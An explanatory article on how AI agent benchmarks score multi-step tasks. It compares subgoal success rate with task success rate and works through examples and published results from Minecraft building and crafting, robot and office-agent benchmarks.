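# Subgoal success rate and task success rate as measures of multi-step task completion by AI agents

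## What do subgoal success rate and task success rate measure?

Subgoal success rate and task success rate are two ways of scoring an AI agent on work that has several parts. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, such as by opening files, pressing buttons, moving a robot arm or placing blocks in a game. Task success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completed every part. Subgoal success rate is the average share of parts it completed per attempt, including attempts it didn't finish. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) report both, because task success rate alone gives the same score to an agent that does most of a long job and one that does none of it.

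Suppose the task is to lay one place at a table in a simulated kitchen, with four requirements: a plate on the table, a fork to its left, a knife to its right, and a glass of water. Each requirement is a subgoal, a part of the task that gets its own verdict. The verdict comes from a check, which here could be a few lines of code that read the objects' positions from the simulator. Elsewhere, a second AI model or a person does the checking. One attempt by one agent is a run, also called an episode, trial or rollout. A subgoal can require a change or require that something stay as it is. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark in which agents play the video game League of Legends, some subgoals require buying an item, while others require only staying alive or leaving an ability unlearned.

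Here are five invented runs at the table-laying task.

| Run | Plate | Fork | Knife | Water | Subgoals met | Share | Task complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 | 100% | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 | 75% | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 of 4 | 75% | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 of 4 | 50% | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | 0 of 4 | 0% | no |

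Write g for the number of subgoals a task requires and d for the number the agent completed. For M tasks with one run each, the two rates are:

subgoal success rate = (d₁/g₁ + d₂/g₂ + … + d_M/g_M) / M

task success rate = (number of tasks in which d = g) / M

*TeamCraft* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2024), a Minecraft benchmark, defines both rates this way. When an agent runs the same task several times, as in the table, each run counts once in the average. The subgoal success rate of the five runs is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 60%, and the task success rate is 1/5 = 20%.

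A completed run adds a full 1 to both sums. A failed run adds nothing to task success and something between 0 and 1 to the other sum. So the subgoal rate can never be the lower of the two, and the whole gap between them comes from failed runs. With S for the subgoal success rate, T for the task success rate and F for the average share of subgoals met in the failed runs:

S = T + (1 − T) × F

In the example, F is 50%, so S is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, as before. Rearranging the formula gives F = (S − T) / (1 − T), so both rates together show how far the failed runs got on average. Neither rate determines the other. An agent that finished three of five runs and completed no subgoals in the other two would also have a subgoal success rate of 60%, but its task success rate would be 60% instead of 20%.

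### Averaging per task or pooling the subgoals

The formula above calculates the share of subgoals met in each task, then averages those shares across tasks. One could instead pool the subgoals of all tasks and calculate the fraction the agent met. The two methods give the same result if every task has the same number of subgoals, but otherwise their results can differ widely.

Suppose one task has 2 subgoals and another has 20. Agent A completes 2 of 2 in the small task and 5 of 20 in the large one, so it scores (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5% when averaged per task and 7/22, or 31.8%, when pooled. Agent B completes 0 of 2 and 18 of 20, so it scores 45% when averaged per task and 81.8% when pooled. Agent A scores higher with per-task averaging and agent B with pooling, because pooling gives the large task ten times the weight of the small one.

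Pooling subgoals across tasks is a sensible way to measure how much of the total work got done, but it gives more weight to tasks with more subgoals. The number of subgoals often reflects how finely someone divided a task, which has little to do with how much the task matters, so per-task averaging seems the safer default. Tasks in *ClawMark* (2026), a benchmark for agents acting as office coworkers, have between 6 and 29 checks, so pooling would give the task with the most checks almost five times as much weight as the task with the fewest.

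Subgoals within a task can also be weighted equally or unequally. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate apps, uses the simplest rule and gives every subgoal equal credit, so a run that completes two of a task's five subgoals scores 0.4. In *ClawMark* each check has a weight, and a run's score is the weight of the checks it passed divided by the total weight.

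A third arrangement groups the checks into checkpoints. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave browser agents 110 tasks that each end in a document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task has four to nine checkpoints, and each checkpoint has several yes-or-no steps. One partial score averages the share of steps passed in each checkpoint. Another is the share of all the task's steps passed, which gives more weight to checkpoints with more steps. Perplexity's Comet, the best agent they tested, scored 70.0% by the first method and 64.7% by the second. On slide decks it scored 67.5% and 59.7%. The second score is lower because Comet tended to do worse on checkpoints with more steps. Its task success rate was 2.7%, or three of the 110 tasks, which doesn't depend on how the steps are averaged.

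### Goal-condition success and its later names

*ALFRED* (Shridhar et al., 2019), a benchmark of household chores in simulated rooms, used an early version of these two measures. It reported task success and "goal-condition success", the share of a task's required conditions that hold when the run ends. In the paper's example, the task of putting a hot potato slice on the counter has four conditions: there is a potato slice, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. An agent that cuts the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four and scores 50%. Without the fourth condition, an agent could heat one slice, put a cold one on the counter and still score 100%.

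The first scores were low on both measures. In rooms the models had seen during training, the best baseline completed 4.0% of tasks and met 9.4% of goal-conditions. In unfamiliar rooms, it completed 0.4% of tasks and met 7.0% of goal-conditions, while people completed 91.0% and met 94.5%. *AgentSpec* (2026) still uses seven of the tasks as a small test suite.

The partial measure gained another common name, "progress rate", when Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to language-model agents across nine kinds of task in *AgentBoard*. They credited each run with the best state it reached, not the state it ended in. Ding, Shao and colleagues (2025) report both progress rate and success rate in *SkillGen*. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a "progress score" and a "soft progress score" in *MemoryArena*. *HeLM* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, calls the partial measure "subtask-level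 success rate" and the complete one "strict task success rate". *LOLPlay* uses the terms subgoal success rate and task success rate.

But measures with similar names can follow different rules. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent finds its way out of one building and into another, reports both "full success rate" and "completion success rate". The second counts only the unbroken run of stages completed from the start, so an agent that fails at the second of four stages gets 1/4, whatever it does later. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on business workflows. Its "local-goal completion" is the usual average of per-task shares, but task success also depends on requirements outside the list of local goals, such as whether documents produced at different stages are consistent with each other. A run could therefore meet every local goal (d = g) and still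 fail the task.

### Both rates in a current robot benchmark

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, October 2026) uses formulas close to the basic ones. An agent directs one to three simulated robots through jobs such as sorting laundry, making coffee and delivering items. The agent chooses skills (take, put, clean) and the simulator carries them out, in some runs with failures the researchers scheduled. Instructions may change midway. The benchmark has 1,254 episodes built from 99 task specifications. Most checks are programs that inspect the simulator's state, but a fixed language model grades open-ended answers.

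"Success Rate" is the fraction of episodes in which the agent satisfied the complete objective. "Goal Completion" measures partial success. It is the fraction of required subgoals completed in each episode, averaged over episodes, so each episode counts equally regardless of how many subgoals it has. The required subgoals are fixed before the episode starts and include those the agent will hear about only later. If an agent stalls before the second instruction arrives, that instruction still counts in the denominator.

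When a user interrupts job X to request Y and then wants the agent to return to X, Bernat and colleagues split X into two subgoals. X₁ is the state required before the interruption, X₂ is the remainder, and the required order is X₁, Y, X₂. An agent that completes X₁ and Y but never returns to X scores 2/3. If X were a single subgoal, the same run would score 1/2, with no credit for the work done before the interruption. In multi-robot episodes that required resuming suspended work, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 12 times out of 21, and a small model trained for the benchmark failed all 12 times.

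That small model is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It is the only model for which the paper lists both measures at every task length. The table gives its scores before and after fine-tuning (further training) on example decisions that the researchers generated. Length is the number of successful skill executions in an expert solution. The last column gives F for the fine-tuned model, assuming that a successful episode has all its subgoals complete.

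| Length | Success Rate, before | Goal Completion, before | Success Rate, after | Goal Completion, after | Subgoals met in failed runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (10–15) | 2.42% | 10.64% | 72.73% | 80.35% | 28% |
| Medium (16–30) | 1.71% | 11.74% | 39.32% | 66.58% | 45% |
| Long (31–45) | 1.63% | 7.11% | 32.35% | 52.65% | 30% |
| Very long (46–65) | 0.00% | 3.43% | 29.95% | 53.37% | 33% |
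| Extreme (66–90) | 0.00% | 1.98% | 21.93% | 37.18% | 20% |

After fine-tuning, the gap between the two measures is under 8 points on short tasks and over 27 on medium ones. The gap is wider on medium tasks because more runs failed, and the failed runs completed nearly half of their subgoals on average, compared with a little over a quarter on short tasks. On extreme tasks, most runs failed and the failed runs stopped early, which narrows the gap to 15 points. A small gap can therefore mean either that nearly all runs succeeded or that the failed runs completed few subgoals, and the task success rate is needed to tell which.

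Success is slightly lower on very long tasks than on long ones, while goal completion is slightly higher. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so these differences are probably noise.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters and is far from the frontier. On episodes without disturbances, it had a success rate of 67.6% with one robot and 11.4% with several, compared with 73.5% and 74.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison lists only success rates, so it doesn't show how far each model got in its failed runs.

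### Parts of the result and milestones

So far "subgoal" has referred to two different things. Some subgoals are parts of what the user asked for, such as the fork being to the left of the plate. Others are milestones on the way to the result that nobody asked for in their own right.

Ding and colleagues give an example with both kinds of subgoal, in which an agent is told to heat an apple and put it on the countertop. The agent earns a third of the credit each for taking the apple, heating it and putting it on the countertop. (It earns nothing for walking to the microwave or opening the door, although it cannot heat the apple without doing both.) Heating and placing the apple are parts of the result, while taking it is a milestone. If the agent picks up the apple and stops, its subgoal score is 1/3, but it has done neither of the two things requested.

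*ALFRED* distinguishes parts of the result from steps along the way, though its names for them are awkward. It calls the parts of the result "goal-conditions", with an average of 2.55 per task, and the steps "sub-goals", with an average of 7.5 per task. The researchers tested models on the sub-goals separately. A benchmark that scored sub-goals instead of goal-conditions would produce quite different percentages from the same runs. Progress rates often do include such steps. In Ma and colleagues' example of putting a clean egg in the microwave, opening the fridge is worth a quarter of the task.

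Milestones affect the scores of failed runs most, because early steps tend to be easy and a failed run has often passed several. They can also cause a successful run to be counted as a failure if task success requires meeting every subgoal. For example, if there is already an egg on the counter, an agent can put a clean egg in the microwave without opening the fridge. It has done everything the user asked but missed the subgoal of opening the fridge. If a subgoal list contains milestones, task success therefore needs a separate test that checks only the requested result, unless the designers have made sure that every way of completing the task passes through every milestone.

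A benchmark's wording is a poor guide to whether it counts milestones reached during the task or features of the finished work. Gill and colleagues describe their checkpoints as milestones, but nearly all of the 2,716 steps in them inspect the finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck for details such as whether a heading is bold or a citation sits in the lower left corner. The other 189 steps check whether the agent visited relevant websites.

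## How are subgoals defined when the task is to build something?

Building a house or a bridge has no obvious list of subgoals, unlike laying a table, because the structure may contain hundreds of blocks and two different houses can both be correct. Benchmark designers have handled this by counting the required blocks, measuring how closely the finished structure matches a blueprint (a specification of which block belongs at which position), or writing rules that any acceptable structure must satisfy. The same building can score 0% under one definition and 100% under another.

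Most of the examples come from Minecraft, a video game in which players place and remove cubic blocks on a three-dimensional grid. Each position holds at most one block, so a short program can compare a finished structure with a specification.

### Counting blocks

*TeamCraft* (Long and colleagues, December 2024), the Minecraft benchmark whose formulas appear above, counts each block that the agents must place as one subgoal. Two to four agents share each task, and each has its own supply of blocks. They see the target structure, which has 5 to 12 blocks, in drawings from the top, left and front. The benchmark has three other types of task. In clearing, the agents remove every block from an area. In farming, they sow and harvest a given number of crops. In smelting, they use a furnace to produce items such as cooked food, and each finished target object is a subgoal.

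There are 950 test cases, 50 for each combination of task family and test condition. In one condition, the cases resemble the training data. Each of the others adds something new, such as an unfamiliar shape, material, crop or scene, or a fourth agent when the training data had only two or three. The table gives results on the familiar cases for a 7-billion-parameter model that controls all the agents and that the researchers trained on demonstrations of the tasks. The last column is calculated with the formula for F in the previous section.

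| Task family | Targets per task | Task success rate | Subgoal success rate | Subgoals met in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 5–12 | 42% | 81% | 67% |
| Clearing | 4–9 | 64% | 91% | 75% |
| Farming | 2–14 | 36% | 63% | 42% |
| Smelting | 1–4 | 24% | 28% | 5% |

Failed building runs still had about two thirds of their blocks in place, while failed smelting runs had produced almost none of their objects. Part of the difference comes from how subgoals are defined. An agent that gathers fuel, kills a pig and puts the meat in the furnace has met no subgoal until the cooked porkchop exists, and when a task asks for only one object, the subgoal and task success rates must be equal. The definition can't explain the whole difference, because a larger model with 13 billion parameters had a task success rate of 32% and a subgoal success rate of 59% on the same smelting cases, so its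 failed runs produced about 40% of their objects.

In building tasks, the gap between task success and subgoal success was widest when a fourth agent was added. The smaller model finished 2% of those structures but met 57% of the subgoals. Long and colleagues found that the model often gave the fourth agent nothing to do. Each agent held blocks that nobody else had, so the fourth agent's blocks went unplaced while the other three agents could still place theirs. With new shapes, the model finished 30% of the structures and met 75% of the subgoals. With new materials, the rates were 30% and 74%. Unfamiliar designs therefore lowered its scores much less than the extra teammate did.

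On the familiar building cases, the models' order also differed between the two measures. The larger model finished more structures (48% against 42%) but met slightly fewer subgoals (79% against 81%). With 50 cases, the 6-point gap in finished structures is only three structures, so this could easily be chance.

Counting blocks by position heavily penalizes an agent that misreads where the structure should stand. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model tested without training on the tasks, finished none of the familiar building cases and met 7% of the subgoals. In one example, it put a brick at (7, 0, 9) instead of (8, 0, 8). The brick was one step off in each horizontal direction, which earns the same credit as placing no brick.

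### Eight blocks in a row

Another weakness of a block count is that it doesn't penalize blocks that nobody asked for. Recall and precision together account for both missing and unrequested blocks. Recall is the share of required blocks that are in place, which is the same as a block count. Precision is the share of the blocks the agent placed that belong where they are.

Suppose the task is to lay a row of eight stone blocks at a given place on a plot of ten by ten positions. The table shows how different results would score. "Exact match" is strict success, which requires every specified block and no others. The last column gives the edit distance, which is the number of single placements and removals needed to turn the result into the specified row.

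| What the agent built | Blocks placed | Correct blocks | Recall | Precision | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The row as specified | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% | yes | 0 |
| The row with one block of the wrong material | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 87.5% | no | 2 |
| The row, shifted one place along its length | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 87.5% | no | 2 |
| The row, shifted one place sideways | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% | no | 16 |
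| The whole plot, filled with stone | 100 | 8 | 100% | 8% | no | 92 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | no | 8 |

Using the wrong material and shifting the row lengthwise are quite different mistakes, but they give identical scores. The shifted row has the right material and length, and it scores well only because it overlaps its intended position. Shifting the row one place sideways instead removes the overlap, and recall falls from 87.5% to zero. By edit distance, the sideways row is even further from the target than an empty plot, because someone would have to remove eight blocks and place eight more.

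The filled plot has perfect recall, and it would count as a complete success if task success only requires all the specified blocks to be present (d = g). A benchmark that counts blocks therefore needs to test separately for extra blocks or give agents too few blocks to fill the plot.

### Similarity to a blueprint

Researchers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The filled plot has an F1 of about 15%, and the row with one wrong block has an F1 of 87.5%.

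*BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 to score a model's predictions on recorded Minecraft games in which one person describes a structure and another builds it. The model reads the conversation and predicts the human builder's next placements and removals. A predicted change counts as correct only if the human made the same change with the same colour at the same position.

That rule assumes each instruction allows only one answer, but Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024) point out in *Nebula* that instructions often allow more than one. If a person told to put a block in a corner picks one corner and the model picks another, the model scores zero even though it followed the instruction. Jayannavar and colleagues later checked the test set by hand, removing 461 of the 1,616 items, mostly because the instructions were unclear, and correcting 149 others. Of the remaining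 1,155 items, 84 begin with an empty site and leave the position or orientation open. For these, a program slides the model's structure horizontally and rotates it in quarter turns to find the best fit with the human's structure, then calculates F1. Both shifted rows in the table would score 100% under this rule. On the other items, the instructions specify the position, so a shifted structure is wrong.

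They also calculate scores that ignore one kind of error at a time, which helps to find out what went wrong. An early baseline model had an overall F1 of 27.3. It scored 62.4 when only the type of action and the colour had to be right, and 27.7 when only the position had to be right, so position was the main problem. Allowing the best shift and rotation on every item raised the overall score only to 36.3, which shows that most of the blocks were also in the wrong place relative to each other.

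*Break and Make* (2022), a benchmark for building with LEGO bricks, similarly has separate scores for choosing the right bricks, regardless of where they go, and for the connections between pairs of bricks. It also includes an edit distance because F1 over whole assemblies may penalise small mistakes too heavily.

The score also depends on when the structure is measured. *IGLU 2022* (2022) describes a rule change in a Minecraft building contest. In 2021, each run received the highest F1 it reached at any time. This favoured certain behaviours, such as choosing actions at random, because an agent could reach a good state by luck and then wreck it without lowering its score. From 2022, the organisers scored only the structure that stood when the run ended.

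MineCollab, an April 2025 benchmark of cooking, crafting and construction for teams of Minecraft agents, bases its construction scores on edit distance. White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating Action by Action*, generate blueprints of buildings with varying numbers of rooms and materials. They divide the materials and tools so that no agent can finish alone. During a run, the agents can request a list of the remaining corrections that make up the edit distance, for instance that an oak door is missing at certain coordinates.

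One could turn an edit distance into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the number of blocks in the blueprint, subtracting the result from 1, and setting any negative value to 0. The row with one wrong block would then score 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and the sideways row would score 0. Other conversions would score imperfect buildings differently, but an exact copy would still score 1.

White and colleagues average the similarity scores over all construction runs, but a crafting or cooking run scores 1 if the agents made the required item and 0 otherwise. The paper's main table shows the averages side by side.

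| Model | Crafting (share of runs completed) | Cooking (share of runs completed) | Construction (average similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Models can be compared within a column, but the crafting and construction columns mostly can't be compared with each other, because the first holds task success rates and the second holds averages of partial credit. GPT-4o may have completed no buildings, even though it scored higher on construction (0.31) than on crafting (0.17).

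Like a subgoal success rate, the average similarity can't be lower than the share of completed buildings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore completed at most 36% of its buildings, less than its 47% in crafting. The same reasoning supports the researchers' view that the three larger models did better at cooking than at construction.

A similarity score also doesn't set a threshold for when a building is good enough. When White and colleagues collected successful runs as training data, they kept the completed runs for cooking and crafting, but for construction they kept the best-scoring quarter, 52 of 211 runs. The paper's summary of the data lists these 52 as successes, whether or not the buildings were complete.

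Other researchers don't measure similarity and report only whether the whole building was finished. *CraftUtopia* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that works from a single picture. The team completed the Egyptian pyramids, the Temple of Heaven and Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts in all five trials. MINDcraft, the agent software from White and colleagues' paper, had full blueprints but completed the pyramids in only two of five trials and never completed the other two buildings. These results clearly separate the two systems, but they don't show whether MINDcraft's failed attempts at the Temple of Heaven were missing one block or most of them.

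### Rules for structures with no single right answer

If someone asks for an arch bridge, there is no blueprint to compare the result with. Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026), in *MineCEraft*, wrote 723 Minecraft construction problems of this kind, from walls, roofs and columns to domes, bridges and wheelchair-accessible houses. A civil engineering academic designed the basic tasks, and the team varied their dimensions, materials and wording. Programs then test each structure for the properties that its instructions require:

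- Material: the right number or proportion of blocks consists of the right material, sometimes only in a certain part of the structure, such as the corners.
- Shape: depending on the task, a program counts separate supports or enclosed rooms, tests whether a surface curves, or looks for symmetry.
- Size: the length, width and height match the request.
- Ground connection (the paper calls it physical plausibility): starting from the blocks on the ground and moving only between blocks that touch face to face, a program must be able to reach every block. Any block it can't reach is floating.
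- Stability: a simulation calculates the highest stress anywhere in the structure and compares it with the stress in a reference design.
- Building order: load-bearing parts come before the parts that rest on them.
- Efficiency: the path from each placed block to the next is short.

Most of these checks are pass or fail, but stability and efficiency are graded. In one task, an agent had to build a flat roof on five columns and make it as stable as possible. It placed the middle column against another column, and the peak stress was about 140 megapascals, compared with about 60 for the reference design with evenly spaced columns. The stability score is the reference design's peak stress divided by that of the agent's structure, up to a maximum of 1, so this roof scores 60/140, or about 0.43.

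Efficiency is scored in a similar way. An agent that lays a ten-by-ten floor row by row, and returns to the same side before each new row, takes 180 steps when 99 would be enough, so it scores 55%. The three strongest models in the main comparison averaged between 56% and 60%.

The room check requires at least the requested number of enclosed rooms, so a five-room house passes when the client wanted three. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a structure that passes every check may still be a poor one, although a failed check shows a clear violation.

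Strict success requires a structure to pass every pass-or-fail check that applies to the problem. Stability and efficiency don't count. Of the 723 problems, GPT-5 mini solved 286 (39.6%), Gemini 3 Pro 277 (38.3%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 192 (26.6%) and Llama 4 Scout 3 (0.4%). Two professional construction engineers solved about 90% of a 25-task subset. All four models are well behind the current frontier, so their results are weak evidence of how the best agents of late 2026 would compare with the engineers.

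*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on designing objects such as wheelchairs from parts and joints. It reports twelve separate scores, each from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 95.9 for avoiding parts that collide and 86.7 for stability, but only 19.2 for whether the object works in simulation. The highest score for working in simulation was 22.1, by Claude Opus 5. A plain average of GPT-6 Astra's twelve scores would be 66.5, even though its objects mostly don't work. Part of the problem was the request, which gave only a name and a picture. When the researchers spelled out the functional requirements, scores for working in simulation rose by 12 points on average.

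### A reversal in MineCEraft

Lee and colleagues score their checks both per instruction and per problem. In the per-problem scores, a model gets credit for a category such as shape only if it passes every check of that kind in the whole problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro swap places in the ranking between the two sets of scores.

| Check | Claude, per instruction | Gemini, per instruction | Claude, per problem | Gemini, per problem |
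|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 84.5% | 70.4% | 69.0% | 65.1% |
| Shape | 55.8% | 50.3% | 20.4% | 31.6% |
| Size | 68.1% | 52.8% | 39.3% | 52.8% |
| Ground connection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 53.3% | 91.7% |
| All pass-or-fail checks | – | – | 26.6% | 38.3% |

Claude leads per instruction on material, shape and size, yet Gemini solved 85 more problems. Gemini was also ahead on floating blocks, but the reversal remains without them. When only material, shape and size are counted, Gemini met every requirement in 266 of the 699 problems that have such requirements, and Claude did so in 197.

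An agent's score can depend on whether successes are counted per check or per problem. Some problems contain several instructions, for example when a client orders a three-room house and then wants a fourth room, and a single instruction can carry several shape checks. Suppose there are ten problems with two shape checks each. An agent that passes one check in every problem scores 50% per check and 0% per problem. An agent that passes both checks in four problems and fails everything else scores 40% on both counts. Claude's results look more like the first agent's and Gemini's more like the second's. Gemini leads on shape, size and ground connection when scores are counted per problem, so its higher strict success rate is not surprising.

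Still, counting may not explain everything. Gemini's size score is 52.8% both per instruction and per problem, and GPT-5 mini's is 77.0% both ways. Scores would match like this if almost every problem had a single size verdict, but then Claude's score should hardly have changed either, and it fell by 29 points. Claude may have failed on different instructions within the same problems, or its two sets of figures may come from different runs. The figures for building order can't show which explanation is right, because the two tables conflict for both Claude and GPT-5 mini.

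The ranking may also depend on the prompt. The standard prompt included an instruction to be very brief. When Lee and colleagues removed that instruction on the 25-task subset, Gemini's shape score rose from 47.5% to 65.6% and its ground-connection score fell from 97.8% to 80.0%, while Claude's shape score fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. So although the reversal is good evidence that the unit of counting can change a ranking, it is rather weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was the better builder.

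### Supporting blocks and building order

A subgoal success rate scores each block separately, but whether an agent can place one block often depends on the others. In ordinary Minecraft play, a new block must stand on the ground or touch an existing block. If the eight stone blocks are stacked in a column and the agent never manages to place the third, it can't place the five above it either, and it scores 2 of 8. In the row on the ground, the same failure leaves a score of 7 of 8. A score of 25% can therefore come from one mistake or from six, depending on the shape of the structure.

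When several agents build together, one agent's failure can also make another's subgoals impossible to reach. *Your Co-Workers Matter* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with pairs of agents that each know only their own part of a structure. In the hardest tasks, one part stands on top of the other, so the agent responsible for the top may have to help its partner finish the base first, or explain what it needs and wait. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completed almost all of the single-agent tests, but with basic prompting they often failed when the parts depended on each other. Wu and colleagues score only complete structures. If they scored each agent on its own blocks, the agent with the top part could get zero because its partner never built the base.

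Builders can use a temporary block where a support is missing. Fu and colleagues saw their agents put up scaffolding to reach high places and take it down afterwards without being told to. A good scoring rule shouldn't penalise this. Jayannavar and colleagues cancel every placement that the builder later reverses in the same sequence of actions, so a temporary block doesn't affect the score. If an agent leaves its scaffolding up, recall stays the same, but precision drops and the structure no longer matches the target exactly.

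Removing a support can also leave a block floating, since most Minecraft blocks don't fall. Jayannavar and colleagues accept floating blocks because many of the structures in their games include them on purpose. Lee and colleagues want buildings that could stand in reality, so a building with even one floating block fails their ground-connection check, and the whole problem counts as failed.

Building order can't be checked from the finished structure, because a house looks the same whether the roof or the columns came first. Lee and colleagues' agents place blocks instantly through a game command, and they sometimes build from the top down. To detect this, a program reads the log of placements. Many tasks assign a different material to each part, so the program can look for a block from the foundation, then the columns, then the walls and then the roof. As published, the algorithm requires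 only one block of each material in that sequence. An agent could therefore pass after laying nearly the whole roof first, as long as it then added the foundation, columns and walls in order and finished with one more roof block.

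## How are subgoals defined when the task is to craft something?

Crafting in Minecraft means turning items into other items, such as logs into planks and planks into sticks. The agent has to make the earlier items in a more or less fixed order and uses up many of them to make the last one. The user usually wants only that last item, whereas every block of a finished building is part of what the user asked for. A benchmark can score only the last item, give credit for the items that lead to it, or group them into stages such as wood, stone and iron.

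### An iron pickaxe from an empty inventory

Suppose an agent starts with nothing and has to make an iron pickaxe. The usual route has eleven milestones.

| Milestone | What the agent needs for it |
|---|---|
| Log | nothing, since bare hands are enough |
| Planks | a log |
| Sticks | planks |
| Crafting table | planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | planks, sticks and the crafting table |
| Cobblestone | the wooden pickaxe, to mine stone |
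| Stone pickaxe | cobblestone, sticks and the crafting table |
| Furnace | eight cobblestones and the crafting table |
| Iron ore | the stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | iron ore, the furnace and fuel |
| Iron pickaxe | three ingots, two sticks and the crafting table |

Now suppose the agent smelts three ingots, but the run ends before it makes the pickaxe. Its subgoal score depends on the definition:

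- Final item only: 0 of 1, or 0%.
- Material tiers, with one subgoal each for the wooden, stone and iron pickaxe: 2 of 3, or 67%.
- All milestones: 10 of 11, or 91%.

The run counts as a failure under the task success rate in all three cases, because the agent did not make an iron pickaxe. The tier score also depends on which item represents each material. If an ingot represented iron, the same agent would score 3 of 3 without making the pickaxe. This ambiguity does not arise in TeamCraft's smelting tasks or MineCollab's crafting tasks, where only finished target items count.

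*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used these eleven items, plus a diamond, to measure the progress of Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside its own learned simulation of Minecraft. Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long runs, each in a random world, and the paper reports how often it obtained each item. The paper doesn't combine the items into one score, but all three scores can be calculated from its figures. The table also includes some of the agents that the paper compares with Dreamer 4. VPT is an OpenAI agent from 2022 that learned from gameplay videos, and Gemma 3 is a Google model that can process images.

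| Agent | Final item only | Three pickaxes | Eleven milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Imitation of human players, from scratch | 0.6% | 47.0% | 59.4% |
| Imitation of human players, starting from Gemma 3 | 11.2% | 60.7% | 70.6% |
| Dreamer 4 before practising in the simulation | 16.9% | 67.9% | 76.3% |
| Dreamer 4 | 29.0% | 71.9% | 79.2% |

Practising in the simulation raised Dreamer 4's success rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points but its milestone average by only 3. It was already obtaining each of the six easiest items in at least 97% of runs, so those success rates could barely rise. If the task had been to get a diamond, Dreamer 4's milestone average over the same runs would have been about 73% and its task success rate 0.7%.

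### Ingredients and actions in VillagerBench

A recipe with several ingredients is less like a chain, because the agents can collect the ingredients in any order. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *VillagerAgent*, included such recipes in VillagerBench, a Minecraft benchmark for teams of agents with 100 construction tasks, 100 cooking tasks and 25 escape rooms. Its main measure is the "completion rate", the number of signs of progress detected divided by the number expected. The three kinds of task have their own versions:

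- Construction: correctly placed blocks / blocks in the blueprint. Each block must also face the right way.
- Cooking: points for raw materials obtained + points for actions performed.
- Escape rooms: (c₁/m₁ × S₁ + … + cₙ/mₙ × Sₙ) / (S₁ + … + Sₙ). For each room, c is the number of conditions the team met, m is the number required, and S is the room's points.

In the cooking tasks, agents make a cake or a rabbit stew. The stew requires a baked potato, cooked rabbit, a carrot, a brown mushroom and a bowl. Suppose, using invented values, that a team earns one point for each of the five ingredients and one each for baking the potato, cooking the rabbit and combining everything. A team that completes every step except getting the mushroom and combining the ingredients earns 6 of 8 points, or 75%, but makes no stew. Escape rooms have a similar problem. If a door opens only while agents stand on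 two plates at once, one agent on one plate earns half the room's points, but the door stays shut.

Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CausalMACE*, reused these tasks to test a system that works out which steps depend on which before it assigns them to agents. They wrote the cooking formula as a share:

completion rate = (k₁S₁ + k₂S₂ + …) / (S₁ + S₂ + …)

S is the number of points for an ingredient or action, and k is 1 if the team obtained or performed it and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues' version is a plain sum, so it gives a percentage only if the available points add up to 100. The table compares CausalMACE with VillagerAgent, the system that Dong and colleagues built.

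| System | Agents | Construction | Cooking | Escape rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillagerAgent | 2 | 36% | 74% | 73% |
| VillagerAgent | 3 | 52% | 85% | 70% |
| CausalMACE | 2 | 57% | 79% | 77% |
| CausalMACE | 3 | 65% | 86% | 72% |
| CausalMACE | 6 | 76% | 89% | 69% |

CausalMACE's lead is large in construction but only about 1 point in cooking with three agents. Better planning may not explain all of it. VillagerAgent's figures come from Dong and colleagues' tests with a 2023 version of GPT-4, while Chai and colleagues say they used GPT-4o. (In the escape rooms, scores fall as teams grow because the puzzles get harder with more agents.)

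All these figures are averages of partial credit, so they give only an upper limit on task success. VillagerAgent with two agents finished at most 73 of its 100 dishes, and possibly far fewer. Dong and colleagues also report a "failure rate" of 18.2% for cooking, but this can't be the share of unfinished dishes in the same runs. If the agents had finished the other 81.8%, their average completion rate would have been at least 81.8%, not 74%.

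### Materials as separate tasks

Each material can also be a separate task with no partial credit. Chai and colleagues tested single agents this way. Each agent started with an empty inventory and had to obtain wood, cobblestone, an iron ingot, a gold ingot or a diamond, and only the named item counted. The agent with ingots but no pickaxe would have succeeded at the iron task.

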